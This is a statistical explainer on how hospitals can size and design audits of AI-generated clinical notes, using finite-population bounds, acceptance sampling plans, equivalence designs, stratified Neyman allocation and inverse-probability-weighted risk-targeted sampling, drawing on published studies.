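Winkler and his co-authors make a strong case against using an upper bound as an estimate in later calculations. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. They calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder when they used the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate. This understated her risk, which they calculated as 5.3% when they used the average of a distribution based on everything they knew.

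Drug safety specialists have a similar problem. Regulatory guidance applies the rule of three to side effects not seen in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some of them look more common than they are. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. A hospital should use the bound to state which error rates it has ruled out, and a best estimate to plan staffing or compare two products.

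### Errors in one month's notes

The binomial formulas treat the notes as draws from an infinite population. That assumption suits questions about the software, such as what error rate it would produce if conditions stayed the same. A hospital may instead want to know about the 20,000 notes it produced in March. That list is finite and reviewers never read the same note twice, so each review leaves fewer unread notes that could contain an error.

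If D of N notes contain a severe error, the chance that n reviews miss all of them is a product of D fractions:

[(N − n)/N] × [(N − n − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − n − D + 1)/(N − D + 1)]

The first fraction is the chance that one bad note is left out of the review. The second is the chance that another is left out too, given that the first was, and so on. Setting the product equal to 0.05 gives the number of notes to review for a 95% chance of including at least one bad note.

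| Severe errors among 20,000 notes | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one | Share of all notes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,781 | 14% |
| 10 | about 5,180 | 26% |
| 5 | about 9,010 | 45% |
| 2 | about 15,530 | 78% |
| 1 | 19,000 | 95% |

With 20 errors in the month, as in the example, the finite calculation requires 2,781 reviews, about 200 fewer than the 2,995 from the binomial formula. With two errors the difference is much larger, because the binomial formula would require more reviews than there are notes, but the hospital would still have to read most of the month's output. Both calculations give the number of reviews needed to find at least one error, and reviewers who read 2,781 notes would expect to find only about three of the 20.

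By the same calculation, the hospital can say after 1,000 clean reviews that no more than 58 of the month's 20,000 notes contain a severe error, compared with 60 from the rule of three. The gain is small because 95% of the notes remain unread. The limit of 58 applies only to March's notes.

Choosing notes more cleverly cannot eliminate most of these reviews. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) studied searches, such as those in legal discovery, that leave a pile of N documents unread. They proved that if the pile contains no relevant documents, ruling out that it contains m of them takes on the order of N/m reviews, even if the auditor chooses each document based on earlier results. For 20 errors in 20,000 notes, N/m is 1,000, and a simple random sample needs a little under three times that number. The proof covers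 methods that must work wherever the errors are, which is the guarantee a hospital needs when it doesn't know where to look.

### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

Reviewing a fixed percentage of outputs provides very different evidence at different volumes. Organisations often choose a percentage anyway, because it is easy to explain and looks fair to large and small departments. *Three layers and two revelations*, for instance, describes a team that assembled a decade of breast-screening records and aimed to audit 2% of its data, based on local guidance for clinical trials and on what was practical.

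| Notes produced | 5% sample | Upper bound on the rate if the sample is clean | Most bad notes compatible with the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | about 6% | 56 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 58 |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 58 |

If reviewers check 5% of the notes and find no bad ones, there could still be almost 60 bad notes at any of these volumes. At a small clinic, 56 bad notes would be one in 18, which would be a disaster. A hospital chain with 200,000 notes would be paying for 1,000 hours of review and might get a more precise estimate than it needs.

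Factories made the same mistake before modern sampling plans spread. *Acceptance Sampling*, part of the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, examines the common practice of inspecting 10% of each delivery and accepting it only if the sample has no defects. If 4% of the items are defective, a delivery of 50 passes 81% of the time, but a delivery of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time. A supplier with poor goods would therefore want to send them in small batches. In the textbook's example with a fixed sample of 20 items, the chance of passing changes little as deliveries grow from 100 items to 1,000.

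A better procedure is to choose the rate that the hospital needs to rule out and then calculate the number of reviews. Small units may then have to review a large share of their notes. A clinic that produces 1,000 notes a month would have to read 631 of them to rule out three severe errors, a rate of 0.3%. It could instead pool notes from several months or from similar clinics that use the same software, but the bound would then apply to the pooled notes and not to any one clinic or month.

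### The chance that a plan passes

Before choosing a sample size, the hospital should also check how often it would reject software that meets its standard. Suppose it approves the software only if reviewers find no severe errors in 2,995 outputs. If the true rate of severe errors is 0.1%, the software has only a 5% chance of passing, as intended. But if the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of passing is (1 − 0.0005)^2,995, or about 22%, so the hospital would reject acceptable software almost four times out of five.

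This chance of passing, calculated for every possible true rate, is the plan's operating characteristic. The idea comes from acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects part of a delivery to decide whether to accept all of it. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised the method, and the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. Testing used up the bullets, so the military could not test them all, but skipping tests altogether could have been disastrous. The page stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether a delivery is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. A hospital that passes its plan should therefore still report the number of errors and the upper bound.

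A plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c, the most errors the sample can contain and still pass. The chance of passing is the binomial probability of c or fewer errors, the same sum that appears in the exact bound. In an example from NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, with n = 52 and c = 3, a delivery passes 93% of the time if 3% of its items are defective, 50% of the time if 7% are, and 11.5% of the time if 12% are. Only full inspection can pass every delivery within the defect limit and reject every delivery above it.

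Allowing one or two errors makes good software less likely to fail the review. But the hospital then has to review more notes to keep the chance of passing at 5% when the true error rate is 0.1%.

| True rate | 2,995 reviews, no errors allowed | 4,742 reviews, one allowed | 6,294 reviews, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.02% | 55% | 75% | 87% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 31% | 39% |
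| 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Allowing one error takes 58% more reviews than allowing none. Allowing two takes 110% more, which raises the review time from 300 hours to 629. The larger plans are probably worth the extra time for software with a true error rate of 0.02%. At 0.05%, even the largest of the three plans rejects the software 61% of the time.

The handbook's method avoids this by fixing two points and solving for n and c together. Suppose the hospital wants a 95% chance of passing software with a 0.05% error rate and a 5% chance of passing software with a 0.1% error rate. It would need to review about 31,400 notes and allow up to 22 errors. That is more notes than the group produces in a month, and reviewing them would take all of the hospital's reviewer hours for more than two and a half years. A hospital with 100 reviewer hours a month cannot reliably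 tell these two rates apart. It can either accept a high risk of rejecting good software or set a looser limit.

Deployers can also rely less on inspection. A committee of the US National Academies that considered the FDA's sampling of seafood recommended requiring suppliers to control hazards in handling and processing, instead of testing more often or taking larger samples. For generated notes, an equivalent might be an automatic check that every allergy in the patient's record also appears in the draft.

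Errors are "allowed" only for the purpose of deciding whether the software passes. The FDA's tables for inspectors include columns for one and two violations, with a note that no violation is acceptable and that inspectors must handle every one they find. A hospital likewise has to correct each severe error, even if the software passes.

### Fixing the plan before the first review

The hospital has to choose the sample size and the acceptance number before it sees any results. Suppose it plans 2,995 reviews with no errors allowed, finds one error, and then continues to 4,742 reviews because a plan of that size allows one. Each plan alone has a 5% chance of passing software with a true error rate of 0.1%. Switching between them raises that chance to 7.6%, because the software gets a second opportunity to pass.

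A second sample is fine if the plan includes it from the start. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for inspecting a delivery of 1,000 items. The first checks a single sample of 134 and allows up to three defects. The second checks 88 items, accepts the delivery if at most one is defective, and rejects it if four or more are. Otherwise, it checks another 88 and allows up to four defects in total. Both plans accept a delivery with 5% defective items about 8% of the time. When 1% are defective, the two-stage plan needs about 106 inspections on average instead of 134. However, it requires more bookkeeping and makes the workload unpredictable, which matters if the hospital has to book its reviewers in advance.

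If reviewers find two severe errors and the vendor rewrites the software's instructions to prevent them, the hospital needs a fresh sample of notes from the repaired software. It cannot remove the two errors from the count and declare the original sample clean because, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain, labels used to design a fix cannot also be used to certify it.

### An audit designed as an equivalence trial

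Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024) were one of the first teams to calculate a sample size for auditing a clinical language model in routine use. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* describes their method, which they borrowed from drug trials. The team works at the British Columbia Cancer Registry, which records every reportable tumour in the Canadian province. Their model sorted pathology reports by whether they described a reportable tumour, and did not generate text.

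An ordinary significance test would have suited them badly, because a small sample can fail to show a difference between a model and an expert even when the difference is large. An equivalence trial reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the two differ by at least a margin δ, and the model passes only if the data rule that out. The registry team set δ at 2 percentage points and used this formula:

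N = 2 × [(z₁ + z₂)/δ]² × p(1 − p)

Here p is the experts' expected accuracy, which the team put at 98%. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and z₂ = 1.96 corresponds to a power of 97.5%, which is the chance that a model as good as the experts passes. The bracket is 3.92/0.02 = 196, so the sample size is 2 × 196² × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 1,506 reports.

The experts classified a random sample of reports without seeing the model's answers, with one minute for each. In development tests the model had correctly classified 98% of reportable tumours and 90% of the others, but in the audit these figures fell to 85% and 70%. Gondara and colleagues traced the failure to training data that contained too many unusual cases and to thresholds that did not work outside the test set. They retrained a simpler pair of models on 40,000 randomly chosen reports, and the new pair passed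 a second audit.

The registry then divided the sample into twelve monthly parts of about 126 reports each to make the work manageable. One part can still reveal a failure like the first one, because it would contain nearly 90 reportable tumours, of which the original model would have misclassified about 13 instead of the expected two.

The case is good evidence that a random sample from routine use can expose problems that development tests miss. The sample size is harder to defend because the formula is for two separate groups of N. Here the model and the experts classified the same reports, so the precision depends on how often they disagree. The formula also overstates the power, which it puts at 97.5%. A model exactly as good as the experts has to stay inside the margin on both sides, which happens 95% of the time under the same assumptions.

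The sample also came only from reports that an older, rule-based program had flagged as reportable, so it could not reveal tumours that program had missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, in general, labels from the items a filter selects cannot put any useful limit on what it left out.

The design is hard to apply to severe errors in generated notes. In the hospital group, a margin of 2 percentage points would be 400 notes a month, 20 times the actual number of severe errors. With a margin of 0.1 points and an expected accuracy of 99.9%, the same formula gives about 30,700 reviews. Experts also have to read a generated note to judge it, whereas they can classify a report without seeing the model's answer.

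### Later work on sample sizes

The registry still uses the method. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (Gondara, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a small audit before launch and regular audits afterwards, for example every six months. It cites the equivalence design as a way to choose how many reports to review.

Other researchers have started to check whether published claims of equivalence rest on enough data. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) covers claims that a compressed model, which is smaller and cheaper to run, performs as well as the original. Its protocol also uses a margin of 2 percentage points unless the claim states its own. It labels a claim underpowered, not false, if the test had fewer items than that margin requires. For detecting differences, it accounts for both models answering the same questions, which the registry's formula did not.

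There is no standard margin for clinical use. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) advises researchers to calculate the sample size in advance from the smallest difference that would matter clinically, but adds that acceptable thresholds for many measures are still being settled.

A newer approach uses a second language model as a judge, so that experts read fewer outputs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out when this saves expert time. The judge accepts a share s of correct answers and a share α of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is θ, it accepts a share q = sθ + α(1 − θ) of all answers, so θ = (q − α)/(s − α). Experts still have to label some answers to estimate s and α. When s and α are close together, small errors in either estimate produce a large error in the estimate of θ.

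In one study, eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers. On a text benchmark, using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed to estimate a model's accuracy in only 6 of 56 pairings, by about 31% at best. On a benchmark with images, it never did. Even a judge that is usually right can be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy would have taken four times as many human labels as checking a random sample directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

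The obstacle is greater for rare errors. To estimate how often a judge accepts dangerous notes, the hospital needs a set of notes that experts have confirmed are dangerous. Choi and colleagues leave the effort of finding such notes out of their comparison. If one note in 1,000 contains a severe error, finding 50 such notes by random review would take about 50,000 reviews, far more than the 2,995 the judge was supposed to save.

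## Stratified samples

The number of high-risk notes in a simple random sample of 1,000 notes depends on chance. The hospital group would expect about 100 but could easily draw 85 or 115. It can fix the number by using a stratified sample. Before the draw, it divides the list into parts, called strata. It then takes a random sample from each stratum and weights the results by the stratum's size. This also lets it read a larger share of the high-risk notes, but if reviewers find no errors in a given month, the upper limit it can put on the overall error rate is higher than if it had sampled all notes at the same rate.

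### Dividing the notes

Every note has to belong to exactly one stratum, and the hospital has to know which one before review. Strata therefore have to be based on information already on the list, such as the task, specialty, language, patient's age or software version. Dividing the notes improves the estimate only if error rates differ between strata.

Error rates can differ greatly between languages. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, had professional translators grade 148 sections of instructions from a children's hospital in Seattle, without telling them whether a person or software had translated each section. Errors that could affect care appeared in 7% of the sections the software translated into Spanish, 41% of those in Vietnamese, 52% of those in Chinese and 92% of those in Somali. The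 software was an older type of translation system, not a large language model, so a newer tool may have quite different rates.

Consultations with an interpreter are another candidate for a separate stratum. In simulated English and Spanish consultations, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that scribes carried interpreters' mistakes into the notes. The evidence for stratifying by specialty is weaker. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* reports possible differences in note quality, but its sample was too small to judge any one specialty.

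If the vendor updates the software mid-month, the notes from before and after the update can form separate strata. Otherwise the old version's good results could hide a bad update.

### Combining the results

Let N_h be the number of notes in stratum h, n_h the number reviewed and x_h the number of those with a severe error. The estimated error rate for all N notes is

p̂ = Σ (N_h/N) × (x_h/n_h)

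Each stratum's rate is weighted by its share of all notes, regardless of how many of its notes reviewers read. Martos and colleagues graded the same number of sections in each of four languages, and the unweighted average of the four rates is 48%. A hospital that translated 85% of its instructions into Spanish and 5% into each of the other three languages would have a weighted rate of 15%.

The grouping does not have to be accurate. Choi and colleagues point out that the weighted estimate is valid as long as the draw within each stratum is random. A poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

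An unweighted sample that deliberately includes many difficult cases can badly mislead readers. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that looks for unsafe prescribing in patients' records. Only 4% of the 200,000 patients in the test set met an indicator of risky prescribing, but the team drew 100 of its 300 sampled patients from that 4%. A clinician judged the model fully correct for 46.9% of the 277 patients with usable data. That figure does not apply to the whole population, so the team made separate population estimates using randomly sampled patients who met no indicator.

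The variance of the weighted estimate is very nearly

Var(p̂) = Σ (N_h/N)² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

where p_h is the true error rate in stratum h. The middle factor reflects that reviewers never read the same note twice. The standard errors below leave it out because it changes them by only about 3%.

### Sharing out 1,000 reviews

Under proportional allocation, the hospital reviews the same share of every stratum, here 5%. *Stratified Sampling*, a set of university lecture notes, proves that when strata are large, this method is at least as precise as a simple random sample. The gain depends on how far apart the strata's rates are, and rates of 0.5% and 0.03% are too close for it to be large. In the example, the standard error falls only from 0.09995 to 0.09986 percentage points.

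Equal allocation takes the same number of notes from every stratum, which suits comparisons between strata. Neyman allocation minimises the variance of the overall estimate for a fixed number of reviews.

The Neyman formula follows from comparing how much one more review would lower the variance in each stratum. Apart from a constant, stratum h contributes N_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h to the variance, and one more review there lowers this by about N_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the hospital could lower the variance by moving a review to the first stratum from the second. The reductions are therefore equal at the best allocation, so n_h must be proportional to N_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)).

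For the high-risk, medium-risk and routine notes, N_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)) is about 141, 190 and 219, which add up to 550. The high-risk notes therefore get 141/550 of the 1,000 reviews, or 257.

| Allocation | High-risk, medium-risk and routine reviews | Standard error (percentage points) | Severe errors expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100, 300, 600 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| Equal | 333, 333, 334 | 0.088 | 2.1 |
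| Neyman | 257, 345, 398 | 0.087 | 1.8 |

Neyman allocation cuts the standard error by only 13%. The larger benefit is that reviewers can expect to find and correct 1.8 severe errors instead of one. If some notes take longer to review than others, the rule in the lecture notes is to divide each stratum's share by the square root of its review time per note. Other things being equal, a stratum whose notes take four times as long then gets half as many reviews.

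Equal allocation does well here only because the smallest stratum has the highest error rate. It did much worse when Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to benchmark questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional and 2.41 with Neyman. A simple random sample would give about 2.8. Most answers were in a few large groups, and equal allocation assigned too many reviews to the small ones.

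Other tests found modest gains. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), an approximate Neyman allocation cut the mean squared error to about 84% of a simple random sample's, compared with 91% for proportional allocation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) covers human reviews that supplement an AI judge. Reviewing a different share of each of two strata reduced the number of human reviews needed by up to 12.9%, in a case where the judge predicted human ratings well in one stratum and poorly in the other.

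### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose D_h notes in stratum h contain a severe error. As in a simple random sample, n_h reviews all miss them with probability (1 − D_h/N_h)^n_h, or about exp(−n_h D_h/N_h). The hospital samples each stratum independently, so it can multiply these probabilities:

P(no errors found) ≈ exp(−Σ n_h D_h/N_h)

A combination of D₁, D₂ and D₃ is compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, if this probability is at least 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the condition is

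Σ (n_h/N_h) × D_h ≤ 3

The upper bound is the largest total number of errors that meets this condition. Under Neyman allocation, each error among the high-risk notes uses up 0.129 of the 3, each medium-risk error 0.058 and each routine error only 0.033. The total is therefore largest if every error is in a routine note:

Upper bound ≈ 3 × (largest N_h/n_h) = 3 × 12,000/398 ≈ 90 notes

Under proportional allocation, N_h/n_h is 20 in every stratum, and the bound is 60 notes, the same as for a simple random sample. Equal allocation gives a bound of 108 notes. No division of the 1,000 reviews gives a bound below 60, because reading more than 5% of one stratum means reading less than 5% of another.

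A clean sample does not rule out the possibility that all the errors are in routine notes, though the hospital may find that absurd. If 60 routine notes had severe errors and no other notes did, the Neyman sample would miss all of them 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a proportional sample. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) warns of a similar problem in election audits, where a stratified sample can be less likely than a simple random sample to include a precinct with a large miscount.

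A hospital could instead calculate an upper bound for each stratum separately and add them up. Under Neyman allocation, this gives:

| Stratum | Notes reviewed | Separate 95% bound | As a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 257 of 2,000 | 23 notes | 1.2% |
| Medium risk | 345 of 6,000 | 52 notes | 0.9% |
| Routine | 398 of 12,000 | 90 notes | 0.8% |

The unrounded bounds add up to about 166 notes, far above the joint bound of 90. The sum is so high because it is the total only if all three strata are at their bounds at once. In that case, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

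Each separate bound also has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that all three hold may be only 0.95³, or 86%. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, a chapter of statistics course notes, describes a remedy called Wright's method. It calculates each bound at a confidence of 0.95^(1/3), or 98.3%, which replaces the 3 in the formula with 4.08. All three bounds then hold together with 95% confidence, but their sum rises to about 226 notes. The hospital should use these adjusted bounds for a claim about every stratum, and the joint bound for a claim about the total alone.

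When reviewers do find errors, the joint bound depends on which strata the errors are in. The same chapter describes a method by Wendell and Schmee that ranks possible samples by their weighted estimate and searches for the least favourable spread of errors across the strata. With Neyman allocation, one severe error among the high-risk notes raises the bound from 90 to about 92, but one among the routine notes raises it to about 143. With proportional allocation, one error in any stratum raises it from 60 to 95. Neyman samples are also error-free less often, in 17% of months compared with 37% for proportional samples.

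The usual intervals based on the normal distribution are unreliable here too. *One-sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (Kott and Liu, 2009) develops a better approximation for stratified samples. When the sample has at most one error, an exact method is still safer.

### When the rates are guesses

Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the hospital is trying to learn. Suppose the hospital guesses the high-risk and medium-risk rates correctly but thinks the routine rate is a tenth of its true value. The formula then assigns 353, 474 and 173 reviews. The standard error rises to 0.101 points, slightly higher than for a simple random sample, and the bound after a clean month rises to 208 notes. The mistake would be hard to notice because reviewers would find more errors than before, an average of 2.3 a month.

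The risk groups might also turn out not to differ in error rate. If every stratum had an error rate of 0.1%, the Neyman allocation in the example would have a standard error of 0.110 percentage points. Klaassen and Lenstra (2008) prove in *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* that when all strata have the same rate, a stratified sample is less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. Under proportional allocation, the loss is usually tiny. With one review from each of 1,000 strata of 20 notes, the variance would be only 5% higher.

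Setting a minimum is one way to protect against bad guesses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses an allocation rule that raises very low variance estimates to a fixed floor and gives every stratum a minimum number of reviews. If the hospital treated any rate below 0.1% as 0.1%, it would review 199 high-risk, 267 medium-risk and 534 routine notes. The standard error would be 0.090 points, and reviewers would expect to find 1.4 severe errors. This is probably the best plan for the hospital, because it keeps most of the gain in precision and raises the bound after a clean month only from 60 notes to 67.

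The hospital could also run a pilot. In the two-stage design of Choi and colleagues, reviewers first check 10 outputs from each stratum, and the results determine how to divide the remaining reviews. The final estimate counts the pilot results directly and uses only the second sample to estimate the rest of each stratum. Pooling the two samples could bias the estimate. When a pilot happens to find errors, its stratum gets more reviews, which dilute the pilot's high error rate. A stratum whose pilot finds no errors gets fewer reviews, so the pilot has more influence on the estimate.

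Pilots this small are little help in allocating reviews when errors are rare. In the example, 94% of them would find no severe errors in any stratum, so the hospital would divide the remaining reviews almost in proportion to stratum size. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes updating the allocation as labels arrive, but this too reveals little about the strata until reviewers find some errors. Results pooled from earlier months are a better guide.

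Automatic quality scores can substitute for missing rates. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that these scores improve the allocation of reviews when the uncertainty they imply matches the variation in human judgments, but can worsen it otherwise. In one dataset, human judgments did not vary within the five lowest-scoring strata, so extra reviews there would have added no precision.

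### Guarantees for particular groups

A group needs its own upper bound if the hospital would act on that group's result alone, for instance by switching the software off for consultations with an interpreter. Suppose that all 10 severe errors among the high-risk notes are in 200 notes from such consultations. The rate in that group is 5%, while the overall rate is still 0.1%. A simple random sample of 1,000 notes would miss all 10 errors 60% of the time. If the hospital makes these consultations a stratum, 51 reviews are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10.

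Ruling out an error rate as high as 5% takes few reviews, and it may be all that a small group needs. Lower limits quickly become impractical when many groups need them. If the hospital divides 1,000 reviews equally among 10 strata and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate in each is about 3%. If it instead stratifies by every combination of four tasks, 10 specialties, three languages and two software versions, it has 240 strata with about four reviews each, and four reviews without an error give an upper bound of 53%.

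In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately spread a sample of 200 notes across all 33 specialties and both vendors of the AI scribes in use at the University of California, Irvine. They took only two notes from each of 20 specialties. This design suited their aim of describing the kinds of edits doctors make, and they included only notes that doctors had edited. The sample could not support an error rate for a specialty, since even two error-free notes from a random sample would leave an upper bound of 78% on that rate.

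A programme in Kenya comes closer to what the hospital needs. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied a GPT-4o-based tool that advised clinicians at 16 Penda Health clinics. From the consultations in which clinicians had used the tool, they drew a random sample of 1,500, stratified by age with proportional allocation. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these for the main results and judged that 115 of the tool's responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation.

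| Patient's age | Consultations reviewed | With a potentially harmful recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 350 | 24 (7%) |
| 5–17 | 225 | 20 (9%) |
| 18–39 | 730 | 56 (8%) |
| 40–59 | 150 | 15 (10%) |
| 60 and over | 14 | 0 |

Agweyu and colleagues incorrectly report a 95% interval of 0% to 0% for the oldest group. After 14 clean reviews, the one-sided upper bound is 19%, so the tool could have been more dangerous for older patients than for anyone else. The same table correctly gives an interval of 77% to 100% for a result found in all 14 consultations, which implies an interval of 0% to 23% for a result found in none.

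Proportional allocation suited the overall estimate but included too few older patients to support a conclusion about them. To rule out a 1% rate for patients over 60, the team would have needed 299 clean reviews from that group. Reaching that number with the same age mix would have meant reviewing more than 31,000 consultations, so a programme has to sample older patients more heavily to rule out such a rate.

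Larger groups can also be too small to compare. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), another study at Penda's clinics, estimated that AI support reduced treatment errors by 17% in the least urgent cases and by 10% in the most urgent. The interval for the most urgent cases ran from a 5% increase to a 24% reduction, so the study does not show that the tool helped less in those cases.

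### Groups noticed after the review

Removing every group in which errors turned up always leaves a clean remainder, whatever the true error rate, so the 95% confidence level no longer applies to a bound calculated from the remaining notes. Suppose a simple random sample of 1,000 notes contains two severe errors, both from telephone consultations. If a manager excludes these consultations as a special case, the other 900 notes give an upper bound of 0.33%. The hospital should instead report the bound for all 1,000 notes, which is 0.63%.

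Singling out the worst group misleads in the other direction. If the sample contains 50 notes from each of 20 specialties and one severe error, one specialty will have an observed rate of 2%, or 20 times the average, even if all the specialties are equally safe. When a specialty stands out like this, the hospital can make it a stratum next month and judge it only on the new sample.

Choosing the groups in advance prevents this kind of selection, but the risk of error still grows with the number of groups. If the hospital reports a 95% bound for each of 20 specialties, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 64%. To have 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold, the hospital has to use a bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n for a specialty with no errors in its sample, which doubles the number of reviews needed to rule out the same error rate.

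## Risk-targeted samples

A stratified sample gives every note in a group the same chance of review. Risk-targeted sampling can give each note its own chance, which rises with a score meant to predict severe errors. Reviewers then find more errors per hour. The hospital can still estimate the error rate for all 20,000 notes if it knows each note's chance of selection and no chance is zero. However, the estimate can be very unstable, because an error found in a note that was unlikely to be selected is counted as many errors.

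### Where risk scores come from

The simplest scores use features of the task. A hospital might add points for a long consultation, an interpreter or a change of medication. Such a score is easy to compute and explain, but a plausible feature may be useless. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested several ways of predicting which prompts would make two small language models give unsafe answers. Picking the longest prompts found failures 1.64 times as often as random choice for one model, but only 0.82 times as often for the other.

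In one study, the best predictors of which prompts could produce unsafe answers were based on earlier failures. The researchers ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each and set aside those that produced at least one unsafe answer. They trained a classifier on the wording of the prompts and these first results, used it to rank the remaining prompts, and generated 150 more answers to each to find which could fail. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of the failing prompts for one model and 18.7% for the other, so most failing prompts were outside it. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures worked nearly as well. A hospital could rank notes in the same way once its reviewers have found enough errors to compare them with.

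A score can also come from the software's own uncertainty, such as the probabilities it gave to the words it chose, if the vendor discloses them. It can also come from generating the note several times, or with a second model, and comparing the versions. If one version has 5 mg and another has 50 mg, someone should check the note. But this method misses mistakes that a model makes every time. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a mathematics model received many versions of a problem about mixing sugar and water. Versions with a ratio that included one cup of water accounted for 86% of its failures, because it kept converting the cup into teaspoons unnecessarily, so repeated answers would have agreed with one another and still been wrong.

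An automated grader, usually another language model, can read the transcript and the note together and rate the chance of a severe error. It can use more information than the other scores, but it also makes mistakes. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated judge with a human on 200 answers. The judge and the human agreed on 80% of them, and the judge missed about a quarter of the answers the human counted as failures.

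### From a score to a chance of review

Suppose note i has probability p_i of containing a severe error, and the hospital gives it an inclusion probability π_i. A script draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each note and sends the note to review if the number is below π_i. The π_i add up to the expected number of reviews, here 1,000, although the actual number varies a little from month to month.

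If note i has probability p_i of containing an error and probability π_i of being reviewed, it adds about p_i(1/π_i − 1) to the variance of the estimated number of errors. When errors are rare, Neyman allocation applied to single notes makes π_i proportional to √p_i, so a note with 100 times the risk of another should get ten times the chance of review.

The table compares four rules, using the error rates of the three groups in the hospital example as the scores. (The standard errors allow for reviewers never reading a note twice, so they are slightly lower than those for stratified samples.)

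| Chance of review | High-risk, medium-risk and routine reviews | Severe errors expected | Standard error of the monthly total | Upper bound if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every note | 100, 300, 600 | 1.0 | 19.5 notes | 60 notes |
| Proportional to √risk | 257, 345, 398 | 1.8 | 16.8 notes | 90 notes |
| Proportional to risk | 500, 300, 200 | 2.9 | 19.5 notes | 180 notes |
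| High-risk notes only | 1,000, 0, 0 | 5.0 | No estimate | No bound |

Choosing notes in proportion to their risk gives exactly the same standard error as a simple random sample, because the precision gained on high-risk notes cancels out the precision lost on routine ones. Reviewers would find almost three times as many errors, so a hospital that mainly wants to correct records might prefer this rule. However, after a month in which reviewers find no errors, its upper bound is three times as high as a simple random sample's.

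In practice, risk scores are rarely accurate probabilities. Broadwater and Broadwater use their scores only to rank prompts. A hospital can do the same by sorting the notes into a few bands and assigning each band an inclusion probability. Like poorly chosen strata, poor scores do not bias the estimate, because the weights depend on the inclusion probabilities, which the hospital sets itself. The hospital has to save each note's inclusion probability at the time of the draw, because probabilities recalculated later from an updated grader's scores will not match the ones used.

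### Weighting the findings

The standard method for estimating the total is inverse-probability weighting, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. The estimated number of severe errors is the sum of 1/π_i over the sampled notes in which reviewers found one, where π_i is the probability that note i is included in the sample. A bad note with an inclusion probability of 0.02 counts as 50 notes when it is sampled, so on average it contributes 0.02 × 50 = 1, which is correct. The same is true of every other bad note whose inclusion probability is above zero.

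Suppose an automated grader picks out 1,250 of the hospital's 20,000 notes, which get an inclusion probability of 0.5. The other 18,750 get 0.02. The hospital expects to review 625 notes from the first group and 375 from the second, which uses up its 100 hours. Reviewers find four severe errors in the flagged notes and one in the rest:

4 × (1/0.5) + 1 × (1/0.02) = 8 + 50 = 58

The weighted estimate is 58 bad notes, or 0.29%. One sampled note accounts for 50 of them, and without that note in the sample, the estimate would have been 8. The unweighted error rate of five in 1,000 reviews, or 0.5%, describes only the sample.

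The true number in the example is 20. Suppose 8 of those notes are flagged and 12 are not. In 78% of months, reviewers will find none of the 12, and the estimate will average 8. In 19% of months, they will find exactly one, and the estimate will average 58. Over many months the estimate averages 20, but in almost no single month is it close to 20.

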